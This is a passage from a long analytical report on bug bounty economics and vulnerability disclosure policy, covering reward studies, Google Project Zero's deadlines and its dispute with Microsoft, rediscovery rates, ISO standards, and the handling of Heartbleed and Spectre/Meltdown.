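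A programme with twice as many hunters found 2.14 times as many flaws. This is a correlation, and software with many flaws or good rewards also attracts more hunters. The number of flaws one hunter found in one programme had a ceiling, which the paper gives as about 40 in its text and about 400 in a figure caption.

Maillart and colleagues advised companies to keep recruiting new hunters and to publicise major updates, which give hunters fresh code to examine. They criticised Uber for designing its 2016 bounty partly as a way to choose people to hire, because this might deter hunters who did not want or expect a job, and Uber needed a variety of hunters. Google and Mozilla had also each hired at least three of their regular hunters.

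### What higher rewards buy

Until recently, nobody had measured what happens when a large company raises its rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in the programme covering its websites and cloud services. The top reward for the most sensitive targets, which Google calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google researchers, examined 957 flaws reported by 487 people in the eighteen months before the change and the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.

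The total rose by 13 flaws a month, or 37%, but the increase was not statistically significant in a test for a sudden jump in July. Tier 0 flaws rose by three a month, which was significant in the same test. Two other Google programmes that had kept their old rewards showed no significant change. The table gives the figures for severe flaws and for flaws that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit, and some flaws count in both rows. The last column is the extra spending divided by the number of extra flaws.

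| Flaws reported to Google | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Cost of each extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | about $17,100 |
| Exceptional merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | about $16,800 |

Each extra flaw cost far more than the average reward because Google also paid the new rate for flaws it would have received anyway. Still, $17,000 is less than the lowest price Miller found for a "weaponized" exploit in 2007.

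The number of newcomers each month barely changed, but a few of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers, and experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters are either professionals, who earn much of their income from bounties and respond to higher rewards, or incidental finders, who are the majority. Incidental finders come across flaws while using a product or report them as a hobby, and once the reward is enough to make writing a report worthwhile, raising it has little effect on them.

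The new professionals may have come from other companies' bounty programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. Wang and colleagues had no data on this. Their main study ended in December 2024, before AI tools for writing bug reports became widespread, so it describes a market of human hunters that has since changed.

### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Reports to a programme may decline because hunters have left or because the software has fewer flaws, and only fewer flaws would make users safer.

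Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that there was little sign of this, and that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. When a vendor publishes a flaw and its fix, attackers break into machines during the patch gap. If the finder keeps quiet, nobody suffers unless an attacker finds the same flaw. Let *p* be the chance of that, *C*<sub>pub</sub> the damage from attacks after publication, and *C*<sub>priv</sub> the damage attackers do in secret beforehand. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

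*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. If software contains so many flaws that finding some hardly reduces their number, *p* is close to zero.

To estimate the supply of flaws, Rescorla took 1,391 from a public database and asked whether people found fewer of them as software aged. Rescorla found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only the 1999 group declined significantly. Even with every assumption favouring disclosure, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

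Rescorla also considered the case in which every flaw is eventually found. Keeping quiet then only postpones the damage, but most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If future losses are discounted at 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by an honest finder. Rescorla doubted that it did, partly because of an estimate that attackers' secrets leak in about a month. That estimate may be too optimistic, since Charlie Miller's spare Safari exploit still worked after a year.

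Readers objected at once. On Bugtraq, Daniel Whelan compared Rescorla to a sailor who stops bailing because the water is not going down. The comparison suits a product that keeps gaining new code, but Rescorla had counted flaws in fixed releases, which do not. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that in his experience people tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla agreed that this needed more study. Later estimates of rediscovery were mostly low, though not zero. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security told Rescorla that the real benefit comes when the field learns from its mistakes. Rescorla had conceded much of this in his paper by exempting research into new classes of flaw.

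The main reply based on data came in 2006, when Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They used the project's records over seven and a half years to trace when each of 140 flaws had entered the code and when someone had fixed it. Of these, 87 were already in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end, and that the average wait for the next one had grown from 20 days to 42.

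OpenBSD's supply of old flaws was therefore shrinking, but slowly. Half of the flaws found took more than 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter attributed Rescorla's different result to the database, which often failed to record that a flaw also affected older versions. But Rescorla had noticed that error and thought it made flaws seem to run out faster than they did, so it cannot easily explain why Rescorla found no decline. A simpler explanation is that OpenBSD's developers were better at removing flaws. Only one of the seven models Ozment and Schechter tried fitted their data well, and they could not measure how hard people were looking.

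After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 brought attention and developers to OpenSSL, the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The earlier count was low mostly because few people were checking, a limitation that matters for every study of this kind.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Both products became safer with age, but their developers were not necessarily writing safer new code. Firefox's bounty ran throughout those years, though the study did not separate flaws found by bounty hunters from the rest. Hunters kept finding flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla paid for 348 from 2017 to 2019, or 116 a year, compared with about 63 a year in Finifter's study.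 Old code gets safer but new code brings new flaws, so a bounty for a product that changes every month has no natural end.

Rescorla's inequality also depends on where the software runs. A company can repair a flaw in its own website without users having to install anything, so publication puts hardly anyone at risk. *C*<sub>pub</sub> is then close to zero, and reporting is worthwhile even if rediscovery is rare. Many flaws found through bounties are of this kind. For installed software, Rescorla accepted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for disclosure by shortening the patch gap.

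One remaining worry is that if a crowd is valuable because each hunter finds flaws that others miss, attackers will also tend to find different flaws from the hunters. The comparison of Chromium and Firefox flaws supports this, since the flaws attackers exploited differed significantly from those hunters reported. The researchers wanted bounties to give hunters more reason to look for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to use.

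### Who earns the money

Finifter and colleagues found that most people rewarded by the Chrome or Firefox bounty receive only one reward, and hunting seldom pays as much as a full-time job. Ruohonen and Allodi also found a large gap between the most productive hunters and the rest on a platform for website flaws (*A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, 2018). They thought the gap probably reflected differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools. The platform checked reports very quickly, but the websites took a long time to fix the flaws.

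HackerOne's customers paid hunters $19 million in 2018, according to *Bounty Hunters Find 100K+ Bugs Under HackerOne Program in 2018* (Dark Reading, 2019). That is about $63 for each of the 300,000 people registered, though many of them probably never sent a report. HackerOne's own *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts the total for the year to June 2025 at $81 million and the average reward at $1,090. Chrome's average reward twelve years earlier was slightly higher, even without adjusting for inflation, but browser flaws are probably harder to find than most website flaws.

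Interviews and surveys are a better guide to the work than the totals. Akgul and colleagues surveyed hunters in 2023 and found money among the strongest motives and reputation among the weakest. Ellis and Stevens were more critical in *Bounty Everything*, their January 2022 report for the research institute Data & Society. The report drew on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University institute that hosted its launch. They described hunters' work as piecework and found that companies were willing to buy it from a diverse group of people but did not offer them the job security and access that in-house security staff had.

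Hunters also depend on the judgement of the people who read their reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of rejected reports, found that nearly identical reports sometimes had different outcomes and that hunters with stronger reputations fared slightly better. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

A hunter who cannot publish a finding also loses a way to show the next client or employer what they can do. In *Report Launch*, a post announcing the report, Yuan Stevens objected to building an industry that "encloses flaws". Secrecy also weakens Waissbein's answer to Rescorla, since other programmers cannot learn from a mistake that a contract keeps private.

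### Bounties in place of better software

Ellis and Stevens also argued that a badly run bounty can keep software full of bugs and use workers without job security to prop up a business model of "rapid iteration and perpetual beta". A company that can buy flaws at $1,000 each after release has less reason to spend money preventing them. People who work in security have made the same complaint. Slides for a conference talk, *RVAsec 2017* (2017), warned against a "Sisyphean BugOps strategy" of relying on fixes to live software, and urged companies to use each find to improve how they write code.

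Nobody has measured how often companies cut their own testing because they have a bounty, but Maillart's figures suggest that doing so would be expensive. Across the 35 programmes, finding ten times as many flaws cost almost 19 times as much in total.

In 77% of new bounties, hunters report a valid flaw within 24 hours, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019). That speed is impressive, but it also fits the critics' view that many companies launch a bounty before they have looked properly themselves. Mozilla changed its rules and payments after 2019 to attract hunters, and its *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $20,000 for a flaw in Firefox. Google has long tried to catch flaws earlier by including Chrome's test versions in its bounty, and Chromium Blog (2012) called it "a big success" to fix a newly introduced flaw before the stable release.

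No company can hire enough testers to match the variety of people who may attack a product after release. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe bounties as a way to find what internal teams miss for lack of staff, time, expertise or money. The lack of time may be the hardest of these to fix. OpenBSD's developers audited their code extensively before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, yet half of the old flaws found later took more than 2.6 years to find. Few vendors could delay a release that long. Testing before release also leaves out Wang's incidental finders, who notice something wrong only because they are using the product.

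## Disclosure deadlines, 2010 to 2025

Bug bounties bring in reports but do not make vendors fix flaws by a particular date. Google's security engineers also look for flaws in other companies' products, which Google cannot fix itself. In 2010, they began telling vendors how long they would wait before disclosing a flaw publicly.

### Why Google stopped leaving the date to vendors

Tavis Ormandy's quarrel with Microsoft in June 2010 was partly about how long the company should have to fix a flaw. In a tweet quoted by iTnews, he said he had spent the five days before publishing "trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days". In July Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) proposed the same 60 days as a "reasonable upper bound" for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software.

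Google complained that vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools. Its researchers would now set deadlines for serious flaws, with more time for design errors than for simple coding mistakes, and publish an analysis if the vendor missed the date. In September Google added that it had set the 60-day deadline by asking how long users should stay unaware of a critical flaw before they were better off knowing enough to switch off the affected service. It did not intend the deadline as a punishment.

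That reasoning applies only to users who can act on a warning. One reader commented on the post that home users did not follow security mailing lists and that many companies had to test a change before making it. Users who cannot act on a warning benefit from a deadline only if it makes the vendor work faster.

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a reported flaw. If a fix came out sooner, the team could publish the details then. Otherwise Google's bug tracker released them automatically on day 90.

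Google Project Zero (2019) explained that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and vendors had never fixed some flaws. The team calls that practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in Microsoft's sense of the term. Project Zero ended negotiations over the date.

### The dispute with Microsoft

On 30 December 2014 Project Zero's tracker released the details of a Windows 8.1 flaw that the team had reported to Microsoft in September, along with a downloadable demonstration program. According to The Register's *Google unveils Windows 8.1 zero-day vuln* (2015), Microsoft was still preparing a fix and said that an attacker would first need a valid login on the target machine. One commenter on the bug report called automatic publication "incredibly irresponsible". Ben Hawkes of Project Zero answered that deadlines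 gave vendors a fair amount of time and respected users' right to know the risks they faced. The Register also quoted him as saying that deadlines stopped vendors from withholding details "indefinitely" and let customers press for quicker repairs.

The next case caused more anger because Microsoft already had a date for the fix. CRN's *Microsoft Exec Scolds Google For Security Vulnerability Disclosure 'Gotcha'* reported that Project Zero had told Microsoft on 13 October about a flaw that could give ordinary Windows users an administrator's powers. Naked Security's *Microsoft swings punch at Google* (2015) traced the rest of the correspondence through Google's tracker. In November Microsoft said its fix would be ready in February and asked whether that was acceptable. Google refused because the deadline was the same for every vendor. In December Microsoft moved the fix up to January, when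 its monthly patch day fell on Tuesday the 13th. Google published the flaw when the 90 days ran out on Sunday 11 January.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, responded the same day in Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015). He called Google's decision a "gotcha" for which customers might suffer. He argued that some flaws are harder to fix than others, that Microsoft had to consider every affected version of Windows, and that most users could do nothing with a warning except wait for the update. He also said that attackers almost never exploit privately reported flaws before a fix is released, and that they exploit flaws published without a fix far more often.

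He gave no figures for that comparison, and it makes secrecy look better than it is. Attacks on undisclosed flaws are hard to notice, and finders sometimes publish early because attacks have already begun.

The correspondence supports Google on one point, since Microsoft had planned to release the fix in February but released it in January after Google refused to wait. Still, publishing two days before the scheduled fix gave attackers a working demonstration and left users almost no time to protect themselves. The best defence of refusing to wait is that vendors would stop hurrying if they learned that Google granted extensions.

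Outsiders criticised both companies. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) called the deadline "a nasty trick" because Google could ship a change within a day while Microsoft needed three months. It still sided with Google, arguing that 90 days was too long and that a company unable to fix flaws quickly should not sell "secure" software. A commenter replied that nobody could test an operating system in 24 hours. Naked Security pointed out that Google's own Android fixes could take months or years to reach phones, and that Microsoft had just stopped telling the public in advance what it would patch. Graham Cluley's *Google says it will be (a little) less evil over vulnerability disclosure* objected mainly to the demonstration code, which criminals could use as a blueprint.

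In February, Google (2015) introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that had scheduled a fix for release within those 14 days. Microsoft's January fix would have qualified. Google also moved deadlines that fell on weekends or US public holidays to the next working day, and applied the 90-day deadline to all its researchers. It described 90 days as a middle course between the 45 days allowed by CERT/CC and the 120 allowed by ZDI.

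Google gave no extension to vendors that needed more than 14 extra days. In February 2018 Microsoft told Google it expected to fix a flaw in its Edge browser on 13 March, and Google published the details at the deadline. Sophos' *Google drops a new Edge zero day as Microsoft misses 90 day deadline* (2018) noted that this left Edge users without a patch for nearly a month, although the flaw helped only attackers who had already taken control of the browser by other means.

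### From 90 days to "90+30"

Because Project Zero usually published soon after a fix came out, attackers could read the details before most users had installed it. Tim Willis, a manager on the team, also worried that racing to meet the deadline encouraged vendors to make superficial fixes instead of removing the cause. Willis (2020) announced a year's trial in which Project Zero would publish on day 90 even if the fix arrived earlier. If a vendor released a fix on day 20, users would then have 70 days to install it.

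Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors wrote patches, and vendors still complained that details came out before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore set separate periods of 90 days for vendors to write a fix and 30 days for users to install it. In Project Zero's example of this "90+30" rule, a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. The table applies each version of the rule to that case and to two slower vendors.

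| Rule | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 100, promised in advance | Fix on day 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: 90 days or the fix, whichever came first | about day 47 | day 90 | day 90 |
| 2015: 14-day grace period added | about day 47 | after the fix | day 90 |
| 2020: always 90 days | day 90 | day 100 | day 90 |
| 2021: 90+30 | day 77 | day 120 | day 90 |

Under 90+30, users get the same 30 days to install a patch whether the vendor fixes the bug on day 20 or day 89, so an early fix no longer earns extra installation time. Willis acknowledged that the rule was also a small setback for defenders, who use the details to test patches and detect attacks. He expected to shorten both periods, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they were still 90 and 30 in July 2025. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days only in November 2026, when it also announced shorter deadlines, according to Infosecurity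 Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

A separate rule covers flaws that attackers are already using. Vendors get seven days to fix these, and since 2021 they have been able to ask for three more.

### The patch gap

Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw soon after a fix on the grounds that attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch. Few defenders have the resources to do the same, so withholding the details mostly hurts defenders. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) gives some support for this. It found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then died down.

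In open-source software, attackers can sometimes read a fix before users can install it. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, measured the delays for 75 browser flaws. Chrome's developers added a fix to the public code an average of 5.3 days after the report and released it to users 24.6 days after that. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the averages were 11.6 and 61.1 days, so anyone following its code had about two months on average to study a fix that iPhone owners did not yet have. Firefox's developers hold security fixes back until closer to the release, and the average wait between the two steps was 21.1 days.

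Fixes for phones can be delayed further. A chip maker may fix its driver, the software that runs the chip, months before a phone maker includes the new version in an update. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial on 29 July 2025 in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but giving no technical details. Companies that build on the affected code then know to ask for a fix.

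In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure but thought that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The notices have drawn attention to Google's own delays more than to its rivals'. In the list as it stood on 3 November 2026 (Google Project Zero, 2026), six reports were past their deadline, and five of them concerned Google's Android system or Pixel phones. The oldest dated from 17 March. The trial was designed to shorten the delay before a fix first protects a user's device, but the list gives the date of that protection as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had dealt with.

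### What happened to 2,131 flaws

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws (4.5%) before users could get a patch. These are the team's own figures for its own reports, and they leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix, which the team publishes as ordinary bugs.

There is little sign in Project Zero's figures that its original 90-day deadline became easier for vendors to meet. Of the 204 flaws from before the 14-day grace period began in February 2015, Project Zero published 35 unfixed, or 17%. Of the 1,927 since then, it published 60 unfixed, or 3%, but vendors fixed another 238 during the 14 extra days. Without those days, 15% would have missed the deadline, only slightly less than the earlier 17%, though some vendors may have used the extra time only because it was available.

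Schoen's averages look better, with vendors taking 67 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2019, 54 days in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The drop in 2020 seems to conflict with Willis's statement that that year's trial had produced no significant change. Among the large vendors, Microsoft's average fell from 85 days to 76 over the three years and Apple's fell from 71 to 64, while Google's rose from 49 to 53. The average for the smaller vendors, which Schoen grouped together, fell from 63 days to 29. If each group had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the smaller vendors would account for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. Schoen warned that this group's change might reflect which products the researchers had chosen to examine.

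Project Zero has also extended its deadline for ten issues, only two of them in its first five years. Four were flaws in Samsung's Exynos phone modems that attackers could reach over the internet, and these stayed unpublished for 136 to 174 days. Attackers were already using another four, and Project Zero extended the seven-day deadline for these to between 23 and 101 days. The longest extension, 216 days, was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

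Project Zero argues that publishing the 95 unfixed flaws helped attackers very little. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, the team publishes only one of them, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw to use. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument is plausible for a browser flaw that is useless on its own.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws given only limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. A course summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks did not change, so publication mainly moved them earlier. Earlier attacks are harmful if users have no patch yet.

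### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

Project Zero reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its updates, but it names neither. Both might have improved without a deadline, and there is no way to tell from Project Zero's results how fast they would have worked.

Economists had tried to isolate the effect of publicity on patching. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched publicly known and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

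In the earlier router example, a fix that came 29 days sooner would arrive on day 31 instead of day 60. With full disclosure on day 0, any attacker could still exploit the flaw for 46 days, compared with 15 after a quiet report and a prompt release. A deadline uses the threat of publication to try to speed up the fix without that longer exposure. Arora and colleagues did not test such a threat directly, but they found that vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggested that CERT/CC had better contacts and provided useful analysis, though its 45-day deadline could also be part of the explanation.

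The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that, in the raw data, vendors took longer to patch the publicly disclosed ones. This may be because finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first. But after adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix.

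That conclusion does not match the model printed beside it. For a flaw of average severity, the model's coefficients imply that a private report was 2.8 times as likely as a public one to get a patch on any given day in 2001, but only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. So publicity may have helped by the end of the period but not at the start. The model also fits the data very poorly, according to the post. The 29-day estimate is the best available, but it is old and depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted for differences between public and private reports.

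Another difficulty in applying any such estimate to Project Zero is that, as the team acknowledges, some vendors fix its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. Part of the speed it observes may therefore come from delaying fixes for less famous finders. Project Zero argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to hire enough people to meet them all. Some followed its lead, including Facebook's researchers in September 2020, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

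### Who else has found the flaw

The other argument for a deadline is that secrecy protects users less than vendors suppose, because attackers may already know about the flaw. Project Zero says its researchers regularly find flaws that attackers were already using, but it does not say how often. Three studies done before AI tools spread tried to estimate how often different people find the same flaw.

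In 2005 Andy Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins credited just under 8% of flaws to more than one independent finder. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND checked how many of the flaws behind a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits had since become public. They estimated the 5.7% a year mentioned earlier, and less than 1% over 90 days. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and concluded that between 15% and 20% of flaws had a second finder within a year.

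Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a second discovery. Herr, Schneier and Morris could count a duplicate as soon as someone reported it to the vendor. Ablon and Bogart could count one only when the flaw became public, so their figures would omit a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Ozment relied on Microsoft's credits, which would miss anyone who found a flaw but never reported it.

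The flaws were also different. Bounty hunters concentrate on new versions of popular software, often with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. People who collect exploits want flaws that will last, so they have good reason to avoid those that others will soon find. The low rediscovery rate for the RAND collection is therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary Chrome flaw will stay secret, as is the high Chrome rate for a well-chosen flaw in an obscure product.

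These counts mostly miss attackers, who tend to exploit different kinds of browser flaw from those bounty hunters report. That suggests a lower rate than the one for hunters alone. Project Zero deliberately looks for flaws that skilled attackers would want, so its rate may be higher.

Even the higher estimate only modestly supports a deadline. If discoveries come at an even pace, a yearly rate of 5.7% means that someone else will find 1.4% of flaws within 90 days and 2.9% within 180. At 20% a year, they will find 5.4% and 10.4%. Fixing all of Project Zero's 2,131 flaws on day 90 instead of day 180 would therefore have prevented between 30 and 110 such discoveries before the fix, many of them by honest finders. But the team also published 95 flaws, where any attacker could read them, before a patch was ready. The main argument for the deadline is that it speeds up repairs, including repairs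 to flaws that nobody else had found, since those also protect users against discoveries that no study could count.

Rediscovery may also happen at an uneven pace. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 13.9% of Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. If attackers' discoveries follow the same pattern, most of the danger from rediscovery has passed by the time a 90-day deadline expires, and vendors would have to repair a flaw within the first few weeks to avoid that danger.

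## Written standards and legal protection for researchers, 2013 to 2022

Between 2013 and 2022, standards bodies, CERT/CC and several governments published guidance for vendors new to handling vulnerability reports, nearly all of it voluntary. A vendor facing a 90-day deadline knows when the finder will publish, but it still has to decide who reads the report, who writes the fix and what to tell customers. Google and Microsoft had learned how to do this from years of reports, while a car maker receiving its first had little experience to draw on. Some governments also tried to assure finders that reporting a flaw would not lead to legal action.

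### The two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two standards on handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 30111, from November 2013, covers how a vendor processes a report internally, and ISO/IEC 29147, from February 2014, covers how it deals with finders and users. A joint committee of national delegations prepared both. Katie Moussouris edited 30111 while she worked at Microsoft, according to VandenBrink (2014), in *New ISO Standards on Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure*, and co-edited 29147. Moussouris wrote in Threatpost that work on 29147 began in about 2005, so it took roughly nine years.

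Suppose the router maker from the earlier example follows both standards. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), the current edition of 30111, requires it to keep an internal policy for investigating and repairing flaws. ISO recommends that this policy name the departments responsible, guard against leaks before a fix is ready and set a target schedule for repairs. It also recommends a response team that acts as the single contact for finders, watches mailing lists and social media for news of flaws in the company's products, and knows whom to call in each product group.

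The other standard covers the parts of the process that outsiders see. The maker needs a way to receive and track reports, and its advisories should identify the flaw, the affected products, the impact and the remedy. Its public disclosure policy only has to include a preferred means of contact. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018) recommends that the policy also cover scope, publication and credit for finders, but lists legal considerations and a disclosure timeline as optional. Finders and vendors had fought over lawsuits and the timing of publication since the 1990s, but a maker could meet that part of the standard by posting an email address and saying nothing about either.

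ISO explains that no single fixed process can suit every case. The committee also had practical reasons to avoid specifying a number of days. In 2002, Christey and Wysopal had failed to get agreement on a 30-day limit, and a year after ISO 29147 came out, Google and Microsoft were still arguing over a 90-day one.

The revisions made the standards firmer but settled neither question. ISO had presented the 2014 edition of 29147 as guidelines. The 2018 edition contains requirements as well as recommendations, summarised in an annex, and the 2019 edition of 30111 aligned the two standards. The requirements bind only vendors that choose to follow the standard, but customers can cite specific requirements in purchase contracts, and ISO names buyers among the intended readers of 30111.

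Price was another obstacle. ISO charged 138 Swiss francs for 29147 until April 2016, when it agreed to make the standard free at the request of Moussouris and Art Manion of CERT/CC, according to iTnews' *ISO vulnerability disclosure standard now free*. Moussouris said at the time that 94% of the companies in the Forbes Global 2000 had no public way to receive reports. ISO's catalogue lists the 2018 edition at 179 francs. ISO has since begun revising both standards.

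### CERT/CC's guide

CERT/CC had handled vulnerability reports for 29 years before it published a full account of the practice, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). The guide was explicitly not meant as a standard. It recommends a few principles, such as presuming that a finder means well and avoiding surprises, and describes disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

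Much of the guide covers problems such as a vendor that stops replying, a leak of the flaw, a second finder, or attacks that begin while the patch is still in testing. Manion joked to CyberScoop that they should have written it five years earlier.

By 2017, though, coordinated disclosure had a new audience in makers of cars and household devices, which often had strong safety engineers but no experience with security reports. Householder and colleagues compared these vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. They also doubted that disclosure habits formed around software would carry over to physical products. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by advising people to use a different browser. Advising them to drive a different car would be a much bigger step, and a repair might mean replacing the device, which can't be done within a 90-day disclosure deadline.

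### Heartbleed: who hears first

Most disclosure rules had assumed one finder and one vendor, but Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, had two finders and affected a very large number of organisations. Attackers could use it to read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory without leaving a trace. The table draws on Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* and on two contributions to the security mailing list thread *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*: a message from the Finnish national coordinator, NCSC-FI (Eronen, 2014), and a timeline by a Debian developer, Yves-Alexis Perez, with corrections from Red Hat (Danen, 2014).

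| Date in 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Google has a patch, having found the flaw that day or earlier |
| 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, patches its servers |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL |
| 3 April | Codenomicon finds the flaw and tells NCSC-FI |
| 4 April | Akamai, a similar company to CloudFlare, patches |
| 6 April | Red Hat hears from a contact at OpenSSL |
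| 7 April, morning | Red Hat offers details privately to other Linux distributors |
| 7 April, afternoon | NCSC-FI tells OpenSSL, which publishes about two hours later |
| 9 April | The planned publication date |

CloudFlare had protected its customers from Heartbleed a week before the bug was announced. Yahoo, Amazon's cloud business, Twitter and Cisco had no warning, and some of Yahoo's services stayed open to attack for up to 48 hours after the announcement. Google told OpenSSL that it had notified "some infrastructure providers under embargo" but would not tell reporters which ones. Red Hat found out because Mark Cox worked for both Red Hat and OpenSSL. Kaminsky's group had also relied on personal contacts in 2008, but its members released their patches together, whereas those who knew about Heartbleed in advance patched their own systems separately.

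Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, thought Google was entitled to fix its own servers first. He said the flaw had been in the code for two years, so another 11 days hardly mattered. Codenomicon's discovery of the flaw within two weeks of Google's patch weakens that argument a little. But the delay did less harm than warning some websites before others. When attackers everywhere learned of the flaw on 7 April, some large websites were already safe and others had not begun to prepare.

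Jussi Eronen of NCSC-FI would have kept the flaw secret after the second report so that more sites could patch. OpenSSL suspected a leak and could not tell how many people knew about the second discovery. Codenomicon had found the flaw while improving its own testing tools and had told only NCSC-FI, which had told only OpenSSL. A phone call between NCSC-FI and OpenSSL on 3 April, before the Finns spent days preparing their technical report, might have given everyone time to discuss a new date. Gray objected to a wider circle because such groups "always leak like sieves", and Eronen agreed that leaks become more likely as more people are told.

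### Spectre and Meltdown: who is left out

In June 2017 Google told Intel about design flaws in Intel's processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown, that let a malicious program read other programs' data. Fixing them required chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies to work together, and the embargo lasted seven months, until news leaked at the turn of the year. Most of the industry learned the details on 3 January 2018.

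Three weeks later, leaders of a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to seven companies, including Intel, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, to ask why they had kept the Meltdown and Spectre flaws so quiet. The lawmakers suggested that companies outside the group might have been "caught off-guard", according to Fox News' *US lawmakers question handling of Meltdown, Spectre flaws*. The replies showed that Intel had not told US-CERT, the government's response team, until the flaws were public, according to IT Pro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government* reported Intel's explanation that no hackers had used the flaws.

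The absence of known attacks is a weak reason not to warn a government, because defenders benefit most from a warning before attacks start. A vendor could have a better reason, since governments also collect flaws for their own use. After Heartbleed was disclosed, Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of it for two years, which the agency denied. A company that sells chips worldwide also has to explain why it told one government and not another. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) described how Intel had reportedly already told some Chinese customers, and Senator John Thune named Huawei among the companies that knew before the public.

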